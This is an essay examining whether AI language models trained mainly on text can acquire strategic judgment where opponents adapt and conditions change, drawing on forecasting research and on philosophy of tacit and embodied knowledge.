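# Can text-trained AI models acquire judgment where opponents adapt and conditions change?

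## How the models are trained, and the argument that they cannot learn judgment

Strategic judgment is the ability to choose well when the facts are incomplete, others are pursuing their own aims, and no rule settles the matter. Generals, diplomats, executives with a rival and investors in a changing market all need it. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, get most of their knowledge from written text, and people who work in these fields disagree about whether such a system can acquire strategic judgment. Sceptics hold that this judgment comes from practice, from having a body, or from living with the results of one's decisions, and that little of this is ever written down. The question already matters in military operations, where AI is shaping how commanders interpret sensor data and assess threats, according to Mackiewicz (2026) in *AI, Human Judgment,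 And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*.

### How a language model is made

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first train it to predict text. At each point in a passage, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). An algorithm then compares those probabilities with the token that really came next and shifts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. The usual measure of error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the true token, so a probability of 0.5 means an error of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 means an error of 4.6. The network learns whatever regularities reduce this error, without being given rules of grammar or a list of historical facts. From accounts of sieges and mergers, it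 learns something about how such events tend to go.

This stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts. It produces a base model, which can continue almost any document but does not consistently respond to questions with answers.

Developers then tune the base model on human examples and ratings. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it further on chosen material, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's outputs, and training makes the kind of output they prefer more likely. The raters usually judge an answer without seeing what would happen if somebody acted on it.

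The next stage is reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can score. The model attempts a mathematics problem or a piece of code many times, the program marks each attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to the successes. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) reproduced the whole training sequence on a small scale using chess. They pre-trained models on records of human games, fine-tuned them on sample lines of play, and set them puzzles with a reward of 1 if every move matched the solution and 0 otherwise. For language models, reinforcement learning has to start from a pre-trained model, because a network with random weights would almost never produce a success to reward. In the chess experiments, though, the best recipes devoted a larger share of the computing budget to reinforcement learning as that budget grew, rising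 from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million weights.

Commercial developers have moved the same way. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes 2018 to 2023 as the era of pre-training, when OpenAI got much of its progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 by scaling up that one stage a millionfold. According to the paper, developers have since added large amounts of reinforcement learning on top. OpenAI's announcement of its model, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits research on both pre-training and reinforcement learning.

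The Chinese company DeepSeek describes its training methods in more detail. According to its technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it trains a separate expert model for each of several domains, including mathematics, coding and work as an agent. It fine-tunes each expert, applies reinforcement learning, and then trains a single model to reproduce what the experts would have written. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the report on a later model, describes a pre-training corpus of 45 trillion tokens, with seven text-only tokens for every token from material that includes images. Each of that model's reinforcement learning tasks consists of a problem, an environment to work in and a way to verify the result. Some environments contain imitations of ordinary business software, which the developers built partly from cases where earlier models had failed.

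An agent is a model with tools, plus software that lets it use them in a loop. Suppose an official asks an agent with a search tool whether a ceasefire will last the month. The model writes a search query, and the software runs it and adds the results to the model's input. The model then writes another query based on those results, and after several rounds it answers. An agent can therefore use a report published this morning, long after its training ended. Searching does not by itself change the model's weights, so whatever skill the model has in reading that report comes from its training.

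A text-trained model is a language model whose knowledge comes mainly from predicting written text, even if later training adds feedback from people or from outcomes. By late 2026, the label no longer describes the whole of a model's training. Outsiders can see this fairly well in DeepSeek's case. They have less evidence for most of the leading models because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, the public knows little about how developers make them.

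### Opponents, changing conditions and the scoring of forecasts

Past patterns can stop holding for two different reasons, and the sceptical argument leans on both.

In an adversarial domain, other agents gain from your mistakes and adapt to what you do. A poker player who bets heavily only with strong cards will do well until the other players notice and start folding. The strategy then fails even though the cards and the rules have not changed.

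In a non-stationary domain, the relation between evidence and outcome changes over time, with or without an opponent. Suppose a country fixes prices and then, after a change of regime, frees them. Under the controls, too much money in circulation shows up as queues and empty shelves; afterwards it shows up as rising prices. An analyst with thirty years of data from the old system will misread the new one. War is both adversarial and non-stationary. An army that has studied last year's offensives meets an enemy that has studied them too and may have new weapons.

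When opponents adapt or conditions change, the result is distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model learned from and the cases it is used on. The damage is easiest to see by scoring forecasts. The Brier score is the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 0.5 always scores 0.25. Someone who correctly believes the chance is 0.8 can expect an average score of 0.16 by saying 0.8 and 0.20 by saying 1, so exaggerating confidence makes the expected score worse.

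Suppose that one troop build-up in ten has led to war, and a forecaster has learned to say 0.1 each time. Her average score is 0.09. If conditions change so that half of all build-ups lead to war and she still says 0.1, her average rises to 0.41, which is worse than the 0.25 she would get by knowing nothing and always saying 0.5. The score is also only a partial measure of judgment, because it measures how accurately people or models predict, and choosing well takes more than accurate prediction.

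### The sceptical argument

Several writers have put forward parts of the case against text-trained models. Put together, it runs as follows.

1. Strategic judgment rests largely on tacit, embodied or experiential knowledge.
2. Text does not carry that knowledge.
3. A model trained on text has no other way to get it.
4. What the model learns instead fails when opponents adapt or conditions change.

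So nobody should rely on such a model in a novel crisis, meaning an urgent, high-stakes situation with no closely similar past cases.

Tacit knowledge is knowledge a person uses but does not, or cannot, put into words. Embodied knowledge depends on having and using a body, and experiential knowledge comes from acting and bearing the consequences, as opposed to reading about them. The claim that command depends on such knowledge is old. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, take it from the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who wrote of the commander's *coup d'œil*, an "inward eye" that finds the decisive point while reports are still incomplete or deceptive. They treat it as partly inborn but developed through education, operational experience and repeated practice in deciding for oneself. Officers get much of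 their education from books, so even this account gives text some role. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat mainly worry that commanders who lean on AI will stop forming their own judgment, and they do not argue that machines must give worse advice.

Business scholars have a similar view, which Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) set out in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* before testing it. On this view, much of what makes strategy effective is tacit, socially embedded and developed through practice, and a system without a body or experience of working in an organisation may misread the signals that matter.

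The fullest statement of the claim that text leaves this knowledge out is *Experts Have World Models. LLMs Have Word Models*, an essay by Ankit, an engineer who works on reinforcement learning for agents. He calls text the residue of action. An investor who publishes a thesis does not publish the size of her position, the timing that hid her intentions, or what she would do tomorrow if she turned out to be wrong. In another of his examples, a newcomer needs an overloaded designer to review some drafts. A chatbot writes a polite request that ends with "no rush", and a friend in finance finds it perfect. A coworker of three years says the request will fail because the designer sorts her messages by urgency and this one is marked as not urgent.

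The coworker example is a good one, but it supports less than the premise needs. When asked for an opinion, the coworker explains the whole thing in a few sentences, so the knowledge could have been written down. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points to things that are harder to write down, such as the tension in a voice or the distance at which people stand, which humans perceive directly and a model must reconstruct from words. The Institute for Security and Technology's *National Security and Policy Implications of World Models* (2026) makes the related claim that language models are inherently limited in comprehending physical reality. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) challenges a blanket version of the premise. It observes that AI systems have plainly acquired some tacit knowledge already, since understanding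 ordinary language takes a good deal of it, but says it is unclear whether they can acquire every form.

The premise that a text-trained model learns only from text is the most vulnerable to changes in training, because reinforcement learning lets a model act and gives it a result. Ankit more or less concedes this, since he proposes training models among other self-interested agents and grading them on what happens after their move. His complaint is therefore about how developers train models now, not about a permanent limit on what a language model can learn. He does see a practical obstacle, because nobody knows whether an email in a negotiation was the right one until the negotiation closes. The domains that *DeepSeek-V4* names fit his complaint fairly well, since the answer to a mathematics problem, for example, does not change when somebody starts solving it.

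The conclusion depends heavily on the last premise, the claim about failure. The other three premises, if true, show only that a model lacks the kind of knowledge a seasoned negotiator has. It might still do well by another route, such as having absorbed far more cases than any person could live through. Ankit argues that it will not. He says a model told to negotiate aggressively will do so consistently, so a human opponent can probe it, find the pattern and exploit it without the model detecting that it is being tested. Traders can lose money through the same fault. When a trader acts on a signal, others detect this and the advantage shrinks, and eventually somebody fakes the signal to take his money. Researchers can test these claims about behaviour without first settling what tacit knowledge is.

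### The unstated premise

Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion does not follow unless the human who would decide instead does better. Proponents seldom state this fifth premise, but the argument needs it because somebody has to decide in a crisis, and setting the model aside means relying more heavily on a person. Suppose an adviser's forecasts average a Brier score of 0.22, which is poor, barely better than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% every time. If the minister who would otherwise decide alone averages 0.28, ignoring the adviser still makes her forecasts worse.

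In a study by Csaszar and colleagues, the best language model did better than managers and investors at predicting which projects would raise more money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The study used 30 technology projects that were still raising money in the autumn of 2025, all launched after the models' training data ended. The models, 346 managers and three investors with MBA training read the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words. The researchers compared each predicted ranking with the real one, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than chance. The managers' combined ranking scored 0.19, the three investors scored between 0.04 and 0.45, and the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.74. Gemini put about 79% of pairs of projects in the right order, compared with 67% for the best investor.

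With only 30 projects, the gap between that model and the best investor could still be luck (p = 0.063), but the evidence that it beat the managers is much stronger (p = 0.001). The setting also favored a text-trained model. Everyone worked from a written summary, so investors who are good at judging founders in person could not use that skill, and no project changed course because a forecaster had picked it. The result is a reason to stop assuming the fifth premise, but it cannot show that the premise is false for a head of government in the second week of a war.

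Human decisions also become less reliable in a crisis because of stress, uncertainty and pressure from the organisation, and Mackiewicz adds that short deadlines make this worse. Ankit grants in a footnote that opponents exploit humans too, but replies that humans, unlike language models, learn from it over a career. That is a real advantage in the kinds of dispute people encounter during their careers. But a novel crisis by definition has no close precedents, so the experienced human also faces a distribution shift, and the sceptic has to show how much of a career's learning carries over.

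## What strategic judgment is and when anyone can acquire it

How much experience helps in a new crisis depends on what a person has learned from it. A general with thirty years' service may have learned to read a battle, or he may only have become more confident. Telling which requires both philosophers' descriptions of good judgment and the methods psychologists developed much later to score it.

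### Judgment, knowledge and prediction

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle called good judgment in action *phronesis*, usually translated as practical wisdom. It concerns matters that people's actions can change. It also requires familiarity with particular cases, which is why he thought a young person could excel at geometry but still lack practical wisdom. He distinguished it from cleverness, the ability to achieve whatever one wants, because practical wisdom also requires good aims.

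Clausewitz shared Aristotle's doubts about rules, though he did not require a commander with *coup d'œil* to have good aims. He said that no model of the art of war can support a commander at all times, because "talent and genius operate outside the rules" (quoted in Goldfarb and Lindsay, *Artificial Intelligence in War*, 2020). Isaiah Berlin, the twentieth-century historian of ideas, took a similar view of statesmen in his essay on political judgment. He was describing tacit knowledge when he argued that a statesman like Bismarck can tell what fits together and which means will work in a situation that will never recur, often without being able to explain how he knows.

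Strategic judgment is closer to what Clausewitz and Berlin described than to Aristotle's virtue, since a general fighting for an aggressor can have it. He chooses well if his choice serves his side's goals, given what he could have known at the time.

Judgment is different from knowing a great deal. Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist who builds forecasting models, describes expertise as an unusual accumulation of facts about a subject, and says that experts don't need judgment and aren't trained in it. For example, a scholar can know every clause of an arms treaty without knowing when to walk out of the talks.

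Prediction is harder to separate from judgment. In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) treat a decision as combining data, prediction and judgment to produce an action. They define prediction as filling in missing information from the available data, and judgment as deciding what the possible outcomes are worth. The National Interest's *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War* gives an example: an AI can predict rain, but a person must decide whether the risk of getting wet justifies the bother of carrying an umbrella.

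The same split appears in a graver choice, where a minister must either send an ultimatum or wait. Her forecasters put the chance of war at 10% if she sends it and 2% if she waits. If there is no war, the ultimatum gets her a concession that she values at 10 points, and waiting gets her nothing. If she counts war as a loss of 100 points, the ultimatum is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1 and waiting is worth −0.02 × 100 = −2, so she should send it. If she counts war as a loss of 200 points, the values become −11 and −4, so she should wait, even though the forecasts are the same.

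Goldfarb and Lindsay use "judgment" to mean deciding how many points each outcome is worth. Strategic judgment also includes coming up with the options. In this case, a private message through a neutral country might have been better than either of the two considered.

Suppose a general attacks a fortress on a whim and wins because the defenders' powder is wet. He made a bad choice and got a good result, so his victory is no evidence of judgment. Even a run of victories can be luck. If 1,000 generals with no skill each fought five evenly matched battles, about 31 of them would win all five, and historians would probably study those 31. Any theory of judgment built on famous winners, including Berlin's, could therefore mistake luck for skill. The political scientist Richard Betts raised the possibility that strategy is an illusion because nobody can reliably assess skill at it. Friedman and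 Zeckhauser, in *Strategy Is Only Partly an Illusion*, reply that researchers can objectively assess one critical component of strategy, which they call relative foresight.

The other case is a forecaster whose forecasts prove accurate over hundreds of questions but who cannot say what the minister should do. She lacks strategic judgment because she has no view of what a concession is worth and has not looked for a third option. But the minister still needs her forecasts. If the real chance of war after an ultimatum is 40%, a minister who believes it is 10% will choose badly even if her values are sound. Forecasting accuracy is therefore evidence about one ingredient of judgment, the one researchers can measure best.

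Goldfarb and Lindsay expect machines to do best where data are plentiful and goals are clear, as in logistics, and people to keep the advantage where data are sparse and goals are disputed, as in strategy and command. They add that in complicated situations nobody can specify in advance how much each outcome is worth, so each new prediction calls for another human decision about what matters. They are right that somebody has to decide what a war is for, but this is mainly an argument about who should set the goals. An adviser can work from goals that a minister has stated and ask her about the hard trade-offs. Their argument also doesn't establish that people cope well with sparse data, which depends on how they learn.

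### How experienced people decide quickly

The psychologist Gary Klein found an ordinary mechanism behind something very like the commander's quick grasp of a situation. In the 1980s, he and two colleagues studied the commanders of firefighting companies, who have no time to list options and compare them. The researchers expected each commander to weigh just two options, but the commanders usually came up with only one, which was all they needed.

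Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, describe how experienced fire commanders make decisions, a process Klein called recognition-primed decision making. A commander arriving at a burning house recognises the kind of fire from patterns he has built up over more than ten years of real and imagined fires. This recognition brings to mind a plausible action, such as sending a crew in through the back. He imagines carrying it out to see whether it would work in this building. If it would, he gives the order. If he sees a flaw, he adjusts the plan, and if he cannot easily fix it, he imagines the next most plausible action. He stops at the first plan that seems good enough, without asking whether it is the best. Researchers have since found the same process in military command and on offshore oil installations.

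The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon defined intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition", so it depends on the patterns a person has stored. Chess masters are thought to have 50,000 to 100,000 of them. When no stored pattern fits, a plan may still come to mind and may feel just as convincing. According to Kahneman and Klein, people have no inner signal that distinguishes a skilled intuition from a bad guess, and their confidence is a poor guide.

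Klein puts more weight on another ability of real experts, noticing that a case is abnormal. Some doctors realise that a patient's symptoms fit no familiar illness and start a deliberate search for the cause. A leader with that ability would have an advantage in a novel crisis because she would stop treating it as a repeat of the last one. But she would still have to work out what to do without a pattern to draw on.

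### Where experience is a good teacher

Klein had spent much of his career defending expert intuition, while Daniel Kahneman had spent his showing how often intuition fails. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Reports from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he went on feeling just as sure about each candidate. He called this unjustified confidence the illusion of validity. When he and Klein tried to identify where they disagreed, they found that they agreed on most points.

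"Conditions for Intuitive Expertise" (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) gives two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must contain cues regularly connected with what happens next, even if the connection is only statistical. The person must also have the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

The psychologist Robin Hogarth called environments that provide such feedback "kind" and those where feedback misleads people "wicked". His best example of a wicked environment involves an early twentieth-century doctor who relied on intuition to predict which patients were about to develop typhoid. He examined patients by feeling their tongues and did not wash his hands between them. His predictions kept coming true because he was spreading the disease, and each success made him more confident.

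Firefighters work in a fairly kind environment, because there are early signs that a floor will give way and a commander who misses them finds out within minutes. But their skill may not extend to kinds of fire they have had no opportunity to learn about. Kahneman and Klein give the example of a fire in a skyscraper whose steel has unexpectedly lost its heat protection.

A stock picker gets plenty of feedback from daily prices but lacks reliable cues for predicting them. If public information reliably showed that a share was about to rise, investors would already have bought it and the price would have gone up. Some pickers will beat the market for years by luck and conclude that they are good at it. Others are skilled at a related task. A financial analyst may judge well whether a company will sell its products and still have no idea whether its shares are underpriced. Kahneman and Klein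 call this uneven skill fractionated expertise. They think it is normal among professionals and a source of overconfidence, because neither the expert nor the client can easily see where the skill ends.

A head of government in a nuclear crisis is worse placed to acquire judgment than either of them. Most leaders never face such a crisis, and nobody has faced enough to learn from practice. The feedback is also poor. American officials who took part in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 learned only in 1992 that Soviet forces on the island had had tactical nuclear weapons, so for thirty years they drew lessons from a crisis whose dangers they had misunderstood. A leader who makes a nuclear threat and gets his way sees the same result whether the risk of war was 1% or 30%, so he may well conclude that threats work. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, in *Human Judgment and AI Pricing*, model a decision-maker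 who can learn what an outcome is worth only by experiencing it, but no leader can learn how bad a nuclear war would be that way and then use the lesson.

This does not rule out learning from military experience in general. Kahneman and Klein list warfare beside poker as an environment that is uncertain but regular enough that better moves reliably raise the chance of success. An officer who has fought dozens of engagements may have learned a good deal about fighting them. But deciding whether to start a war is a different task, and fractionated expertise, in which people are skilled at some tasks in their field but not others, is a reason to doubt that the officer's skill carries over to that decision.

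### How well experts and amateurs predict

Most of what foreign ministries and intelligence agencies do falls between the fire and the nuclear crisis, and researchers have scored a fair amount of it. The psychologist Philip Tetlock reported the first large study in 2005. He collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts on subjects including the survival of multi-ethnic states, the growth of emerging markets and the risk of war. Most of the predictions were for one, three or five years ahead.

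*Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) reports that the average expert's predictions were only slightly more accurate than random guessing, and slightly less accurate than a simple rule that predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models outperformed everyone. Credentials and access to secret information made no difference to accuracy, but style of thinking did. Borrowing from Berlin, Tetlock called experts "hedgehogs" if they applied one big idea everywhere, and "foxes" if they drew on many sources and doubted themselves more readily. Hedgehogs did worse than chance, and foxes did somewhat better. When events contradicted them, foxes changed their minds about 59% as much as the rules of probability required, compared with 19% for hedgehogs, according to *Expert Political Judgment*, a summary of Tetlock's book.

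Commentators have often exaggerated these results. Kahneman and Klein, for example, concluded from them that long-term political forecasting is impossible. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, scored predictions from 1988 and 1997 that ran for up to 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting border changes. The samples were small and the forecasters had answered in a hurry, so the evidence is modest, but it suggests that some slow-moving political questions contain cues an expert can learn. The original study also gave its experts little reason to try hard, because Tetlock had to promise them anonymity and nobody won or lost in public.

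*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, who were taking courses at one of four defence colleges. Each person estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. When they said 90%, the statement was true 57% of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of them would have done better by answering 50% to every question.

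These officials could tell likely statements from unlikely ones, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit. Those who first spent two minutes reading about how overconfident earlier groups had been scored 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who did not. This short warning helped, which suggests that their careers had not provided it.

Officials may judge better at work than the survey suggests, because they answered it quickly and without staff. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 forecasts that Canadian intelligence analysts made as part of their jobs, which tended to be underconfident. Careful procedure may therefore remove much of the bias. But he points out that officials often have too little time for such procedures, especially in a crisis.

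The best evidence that people can forecast well comes from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence community, began in 2011. Five research programmes competed to forecast the answers to more than 200 questions, from oil prices to clashes between China and Japan. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers and won. IARPA had hoped its teams would beat the plain average of the crowd's forecasts by 20% in the first year and 50% in the fourth. Tetlock said in a class published by Edge (2015) that his project passed the fourth-year target in the first year.

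Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, could explain why because they had randomly assigned volunteers to different conditions. Training in avoiding common biases improved accuracy by about 10%, and working in teams or markets added roughly as much. Better statistical methods for combining forecasts added 35%. Each year the project also put the 2% of volunteers with the most accurate probability forecasts, called superforecasters, into teams of their own. Their accuracy did not fall back towards the average the following year, as it would have if they had just been lucky.

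The project even outperformed intelligence analysts who had access to classified information and traded in a prediction market, where a contract's price serves as the group's forecast. A quotation in AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* puts the margin at 25 to 30%. AI Impacts interprets such figures as reductions in Brier score, so a 25% advantage would turn a score of 0.20 into 0.15. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* credits the project's best method of combining forecasts, whereas popular accounts credit the superforecasters personally.

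Unlike most ministers, the volunteers had a steady supply of questions with definite answers and received a score for each one. In effect, the tournament turned part of world politics into a kinder learning environment, but only for events common enough to supply hundreds of questions.

This bears on the premise that the human who would otherwise decide does better than the model. Where feedback is rare or misleading, years in office do not show that a person has strategic judgment, just as a large training corpus does not show that a model has it. A sceptic who says that models lack it because they have not lived through crises needs separate evidence that the people who did acquired it. For forecasting, there is no such evidence in the average expert's record. There is in the superforecasters' record, but only for a small group who are seldom in charge.

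### What forecasting scores leave out

A defender of experienced leaders can fairly object that all of this measures the wrong skill. Tournament forecasters are given their questions, but a leader has to decide which question to ask. In 1962, Kennedy's advisers took days to move from asking how to bomb the missile sites to asking whether a blockade might get the missiles out. A leader also has to decide when to act, and an accurate forecast that a ceasefire offer will probably fail this week doesn't settle whether to make it next month. Finally, a leader who negotiates is trying to change the other side's intentions, which a forecaster only estimates.

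The economist Agrawal and his co-authors distinguish payoff judgment, knowing which action to take in a given situation, from opportunity judgment, seeing that something is worth starting or improving. In their model, better computer tools always raise the value of opportunity judgment, but not always that of payoff judgment. If they are right, a leader who sees options that others miss benefits from a good forecasting machine, which does not replace that part of her work.

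The objection succeeds against anyone who treats a Brier score as a measure of strategic judgment. It defends leaders less well. Their reputation for framing and timing usually rests on how things turned out, and outcomes cannot show whether a leader was skilled or lucky, because nobody sees what would have happened if, for example, an offer had gone out a month later.

Even to a sceptic, persuasion should look like the most learnable of these skills. A diplomat can often see within an hour whether her counterpart is giving way, and she may get this feedback hundreds of times in her career. By Kahneman and Klein's two conditions, she is much more likely to learn how to persuade people than how wars begin.

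### Gooen's case for automating judgment

Ozzie Gooen, who builds software for decision analysis, argued in 2025 that AI could take over much high-level strategic thinking, and that developers could build capable systems for it with existing technology. He observes that the commentators and forecasters he most trusts work mainly from public information. Their advantage is careful analysis, and he can easily imagine a machine copying that. He adds that business executives spend less than a fifth of their time on strategy, so companies have probably picked them for other abilities. If so, a system could match an executive's strategic thinking long before it could do the executive's job.

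Sceptics often argue that AI improves only where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics. Gooen responds that models have also become good at parts of programming that are hard to check, and that nobody can promptly check human strategists' work either. He thinks most claims about a special human ingredient lack a rigorous argument. He expects gradual progress, as with self-driving cars, with mediocre systems finding some use early and people trusting them more as they improve.

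Older research gives him some support. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared expert judgment with mechanical formulas. The formulas were more accurate in 63 studies, the experts were more accurate in 8, and 65 showed no real difference. Formulas do well when cues are weak, largely because they apply the same weights every time, while people given the same case twice often reach different conclusions. But a formula needs both a set of similar cases and conditions that are unlikely to change, and a novel crisis provides neither. A language model does not depend on one fixed formula, so this limit may not apply to it in the same way, but the review is not evidence that the model avoids it.

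Gooen intends his essay to frame the debate correctly, with harder data to follow. His argument is strongest for analysts, because a columnist and a model can read the same reports. A president in a crisis may also have a private letter from the other leader and remember how he behaved at their last meeting. An adviser without that information is answering an easier question, though the gap would narrow if the president shared it. To find out who judges better, Gooen suggests tests such as prediction markets, but he expects most prominent people to refuse to take them.

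## Tacit, embodied and experiential knowledge

Several philosophers and social scientists have tried to supply the rigorous argument that Gooen found missing, most of them long before language models existed. They defend three claims that people often confuse: that experts cannot put what they know into words, that expertise requires a body, and that it comes only from living with the results of one's decisions. To count against a text-trained model, a claim must apply to strategy as well as to physical skills like riding a bicycle, and it must explain why text cannot supply what the model lacks.

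### Knowing more than one can say

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell." His best-known example is cycling. A rider who starts to fall to one side steers that way to stay up. For a given angle of lean, the sharpness of the curve must be inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Cyclists manage this without knowing the formula, and memorising it does not stop a beginner from falling off.

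Polanyi argues that skilled people rely on many small cues without attending to each one, and that people can describe only what they attend to. If both claims are true, no skilled person can fully describe their skill. The argument applies to strategic judgment as well as physical skill. A negotiator who senses that the other side is bluffing, for example, may be responding to a dozen details she never separately noticed.

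The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle reached a similar conclusion by logic in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He rejected the view that acting intelligently means first consulting a rule or fact and then applying it, because people can consult a rule well or badly. A general who knows the maxim "concentrate your forces" still has to judge whether it fits the battle he is fighting. If that judgment required a second rule, he would need a third to apply the second, and so on without end, so he could never give an order. People must therefore sometimes act intelligently without first consulting a rule or fact.

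Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in 2001 that people constantly use facts without stopping to consult them, as when they open a door by turning the knob, so knowing how may be a kind of factual knowledge. Whoever is right, Ryle's argument applies to generals as much as to cyclists. But it does not show that nobody can acquire know-how by reading, and it does not count against neural networks in particular, since they do not look up rules before responding.

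The sociologist Harry Collins, who has studied since the 1970s how physicists pass on their skills, distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could say but don't, because it is secret or they don't realise anyone needs to hear it. Somatic tacit knowledge belongs to the body, like knowing how to balance on a bicycle. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) describes Collins's view that physics can in principle explain cycling completely, but people cannot compute fast enough to use the rules while riding. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and people pick it up by living among its members. Riding through traffic takes collective knowledge as well as balance, because the cyclist has to know what drivers in that city expect of her.

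Collins's best-known case is one of relational tacit knowledge. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, retell how scientists tried to build a new kind of gas laser, the TEA laser. Those who worked from the circuit diagram naturally stood the heavy capacitor on the bench. Their lasers failed because the lead from the bench to the top electrode was too long, and its high inductance held back the sudden pulse of current the laser needed. Scientists who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down just above the electrode, which kept the lead short. They could get a working laser without understanding why it worked. The role of inductance became common knowledge only later.

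This is good evidence that written instructions can leave out something vital without anyone noticing. But people did eventually write this tacit knowledge down. Collins and Thorne accept this, but add that new tacit knowledge keeps arising as a field advances, so the written record is always behind. An army that has just found a better way to use its drones likewise knows something that hasn't yet been written down. Somatic knowledge matters far less to strategy, because a minister's work doesn't depend on physical skills such as balance. Collective knowledge probably matters most, because a diplomat needs to tell an insult from a joke in a foreign capital.

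### Learning from text what nobody has stated

Experts' inability to state what they know does not by itself show that a model cannot learn it from text, though sceptics often infer this. Native English speakers say "a lovely little old house" and not "an old little lovely house," but most of them could not give the rule. A language model also gets the order right, because a great many sentences follow the rule without stating it. Whether a model can learn a skill this way depends on whether people leave traces of it in text when they use it. Diplomats leave many traces, though not a complete set, because they do much of their work in letters, speeches and cables, while cyclists leave almost none of their steering corrections.

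A model may even be able to state what the expert cannot. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports that language models can learn from experts' decisions and put their tacit knowledge into words that help novices. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, by contrast, argues that tacit knowledge cannot be written down, however good the recording tools become. But as its title suggests, the paper finds something similar in language models, so its view of tacit knowledge does not support the sceptic.

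The philosopher Céline Budding argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) that language models can hold tacit knowledge, as Martin Davies defined it in 1990. Under this definition, a system's behaviour must do more than happen to fit a rule, but the rule need not be written out inside the system. Budding sets out Davies's three conditions. The system's inputs and outputs must mean something. A single internal mechanism must handle all the cases that share a meaning, so that the same mechanism produces "Paris" from both "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to". Those inputs must also share some physical feature that triggers the mechanism.

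Davies thought neural networks fail the last condition, because a network represents "coffee" slightly differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee." Budding relaxes the condition. A language model turns each word into a long list of numbers, and words with similar meanings get similar lists, which she thinks is enough for the network to process them in the same way. Her main evidence is a 2022 experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues on an early model, GPT-J. After they edited its weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it also gave the new answer to paraphrases, while its answers about other things mostly stayed the same. If it had memorised each sentence separately, changing one would not have changed its paraphrases. The evidence is still preliminary, as Budding says. Other researchers found that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well, so Meng's team may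 not have found where the model stores the fact.

Davies's sense of "tacit" leaves out most of what interests a sceptic, because it describes how a system stores a rule, while Polanyi's describes what a person cannot say. Knowledge of where the Eiffel Tower is can be tacit in Davies's sense even though anyone can state it. Budding also sets aside whether such a structure counts as knowledge in the full sense, which philosophers often tie to justified true belief. If she is right, a system with no written rules inside it can do more than repeat sentences, but it could meet all three conditions and still give terrible advice about when to walk out of negotiations.

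### Whether judgment needs a body

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the most influential case that skill needs a body. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart described five stages of learning. A novice driver follows rules regardless of the situation, such as changing gear at a set speed. An advanced beginner also uses cues that nobody has defined for her, like the sound of the engine. A competent driver chooses a goal, decides what to attend to, and feels responsible for how things turn out. A proficient driver senses at once that she is taking a wet bend too fast, but still has to decide what to do. An expert lifts her foot off the accelerator without having to deliberate.

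Dreyfus had earlier used this picture of expertise to criticize the AI of his day, in which programmers wrote rules for a computer to follow. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) summarizes him as claiming that skilled performance rests on embodied, situated know-how that rules cannot capture. He argued that experts respond to whole situations, and that what seems important to them depends on having a body with needs and a history of moving about in the world. A program with only rules would need more rules to determine which ones mattered, and then rules for applying those.

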